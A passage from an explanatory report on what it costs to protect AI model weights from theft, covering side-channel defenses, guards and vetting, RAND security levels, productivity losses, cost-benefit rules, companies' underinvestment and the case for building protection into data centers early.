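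The cost also depends on how much leakage a developer will accept. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys ways to monitor a data center whose owner might cheat on an agreement. It finds that tolerating a few kilobits per second of possible hidden communication makes the defenses substantially cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 50 years to leak, so a developer could use the cheaper defenses on every rack that doesn't handle keys.

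### Guards, vetting and security staff

There appear to be no public figures for the cost of guarding an AI data center or vetting its staff to SL4 or SL5. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so ten posts would need about 50 guards. At an illustrative $100,000 per guard, that would cost about $5 million a year.

RAND's SL3 calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or sensitive systems. Screening 500 people twice a year at an illustrative $5,000 each time would cost another $5 million a year. Some good candidates might also refuse to be screened.

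Specialists cost much more. At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's staff, whichever is larger. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200, which at an illustrative $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. At SL4, RAND asks for a team of about 100 or more, so that company would already have enough people. But it would have trouble finding the required ten or more with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, because few such people exist and governments also want to hire them.

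### Lost productivity and delay

Lost productivity is harder to price than walls or salaries. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For the higher levels, some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

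The rules suggest why. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so that others can block it if it looks malicious. At SL5, one of RAND's two storage options lets no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network. Staff can't connect an outside device to that network, even to repair a critical system that customers depend on. If they lose a key, they lose the data for good, because a recovery method would give attackers another way in.

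Suppose these rules slowed 1,000 researchers by 10 percent, and each researcher's work was worth $1 million a year. The developer would lose $100 million a year, compared with a one-time cost of $140 million for the building. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that a developer should put as much effort into helping researchers work quickly under the rules as into negotiating the construction price.

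Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think AI systems can't be protected from states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to justify it. He finds this view reasonable but argues that protection is sometimes worthwhile, particularly for weights. A copy-resistant interface limits how much protecting weights slows research.

Delaying a whole project can cost more than any of this. By Carnegie's figure, each week of delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $10 million. Government accreditation of a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months, and Area Development warns that this could double as contractors rush to meet new rules. A company that certified its own building under the SL5 draft would avoid that wait.

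A lab could also delay pretraining its next model, usually the largest stage of training as well as the first, to improve its security. If a 100-megawatt data center stood idle during a six-week delay, the loss at Carnegie's rate would be about $58 million. If the lab could use the chips for other work in the meantime, the main drawback would probably be time lost to competitors.

### When a control is worth its cost

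A control pays for itself if:

reduction in the probability of theft × loss from a theft > cost of the control

The probability of theft and the cost of controls have to cover the same period, and the cost should include lost productivity and delay. Suppose a theft has a 10 percent probability and would cost a developer $5 billion, and a set of controls costs $200 million. The controls are worthwhile only if they cut the probability by more than 4 percentage points, to below 6 percent. If they also cause $300 million worth of delay, they would have to cut it by more than 10 points, which is impossible when the probability starts at 10 percent.

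Nobody has published reliable figures for how much each physical control reduces the probability of theft. RAND's scores aren't enough to calculate them, because each score covers a 20-point range and describes a company at SL1. RAND's experts also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones improved security most.

The rule is still useful for cheap controls. A $1 million program to destroy old drives needs to reduce the probability by only 0.02 points, which is plausible for any company that regularly replaces drives containing weights. A $200 million shielding project needs much stronger evidence, such as tests by a skilled outside team.

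The value of a control also depends on the other controls in place. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights over the network and an 8 percent chance by breaking in, and will try only the easier route. A wall that stopped every break-in would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would use the network. If the company first cut the network risk to 3 percent, the wall would reduce the overall risk from 8 percent to 3 percent. Nevo and colleagues accordingly recommend completing one security level before investing heavily in the next, except for measures that take years to prepare.

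### Why companies buy too little protection

The $5 billion in the example is only the developer's own loss. A stolen model could also harm national security, other companies or the victims of an attack carried out with its help. IAPS argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security because these harms fall on others.

With a total loss to society of $50 billion, the same $200 million of controls would be worthwhile if they cut the probability by more than 0.4 percentage points. If they cut it by 2 points, the expected savings would be $100 million for the company and $1 billion for society as a whole. A company that considered only its own interests would refuse to buy them, as it would any controls at this price that cut the probability by between 0.4 and 4 points.

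A company might not notice some of the harm. In his Institute for Progress essay, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits. A government that stole a model for its own military might never take a customer from the developer.

Competition makes the problem worse. A lab that accepts a six-month delay for better security may fall behind rivals that don't. If all the leading labs had to meet the same requirement, none would lose ground to the others, though they could still lose ground to labs in countries without it. IAPS proposes a security standard that would also let companies prove their level of protection to insurers, investors and customers. A company that paid for the controls would then get some of the benefit through lower insurance premiums or new contracts.

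These arguments don't justify unlimited spending. Slower research can also harm society, for example by delaying a medical advance, and the calculation should also count that harm. The case for public money or regulation is strongest where a theft would mainly hurt people outside the company and the control would barely slow the company's work.

### Building protection in early

Physical protection usually costs much less when it is part of the original design. The US government updated its SCIF rules in 2025 to require radio shielding within the walls, ceilings and doors. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that many existing SCIFs, if not most, will need a complete rebuild, and warns that upgrading an old one may cost more than starting again. The occupants also have to move out during the work.

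Moving out would be especially expensive for a training cluster. At Carnegie's rate, closing a 100-megawatt data center for six months would cost about $250 million. Adding the earlier illustrative $140 million for secure construction brings the cost of a retrofit to about $390 million, even if the construction costs no more than it would have at the start.

A developer may not know whether it will ever need this protection. Early construction is cheaper on average if:

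cost now < chance of needing it later × cost of a retrofit

With these figures, building in the shielding is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above about 36 percent. The threshold falls if the developer also counts the risk of theft while waiting for the retrofit. It is much lower for cheaper preparations, such as leaving room for a second set of doors or heavier shielded racks. A developer could reasonably include these in every new data center.

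Chips are even harder to change later because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, new security features take years to develop. A developer can ask for these features early without committing to use them, but if it waits until an attack makes them urgent, they will arrive too late.

Nevo's essay suggests that governments could prepare without rebuilding every data center by first paying for small secure facilities that only run finished models. They could use these facilities to train staff and test equipment. If a model was found to be dangerous only after training, its developer could move the weights to one of these facilities within days, although the weights would have been less protected during the training run.
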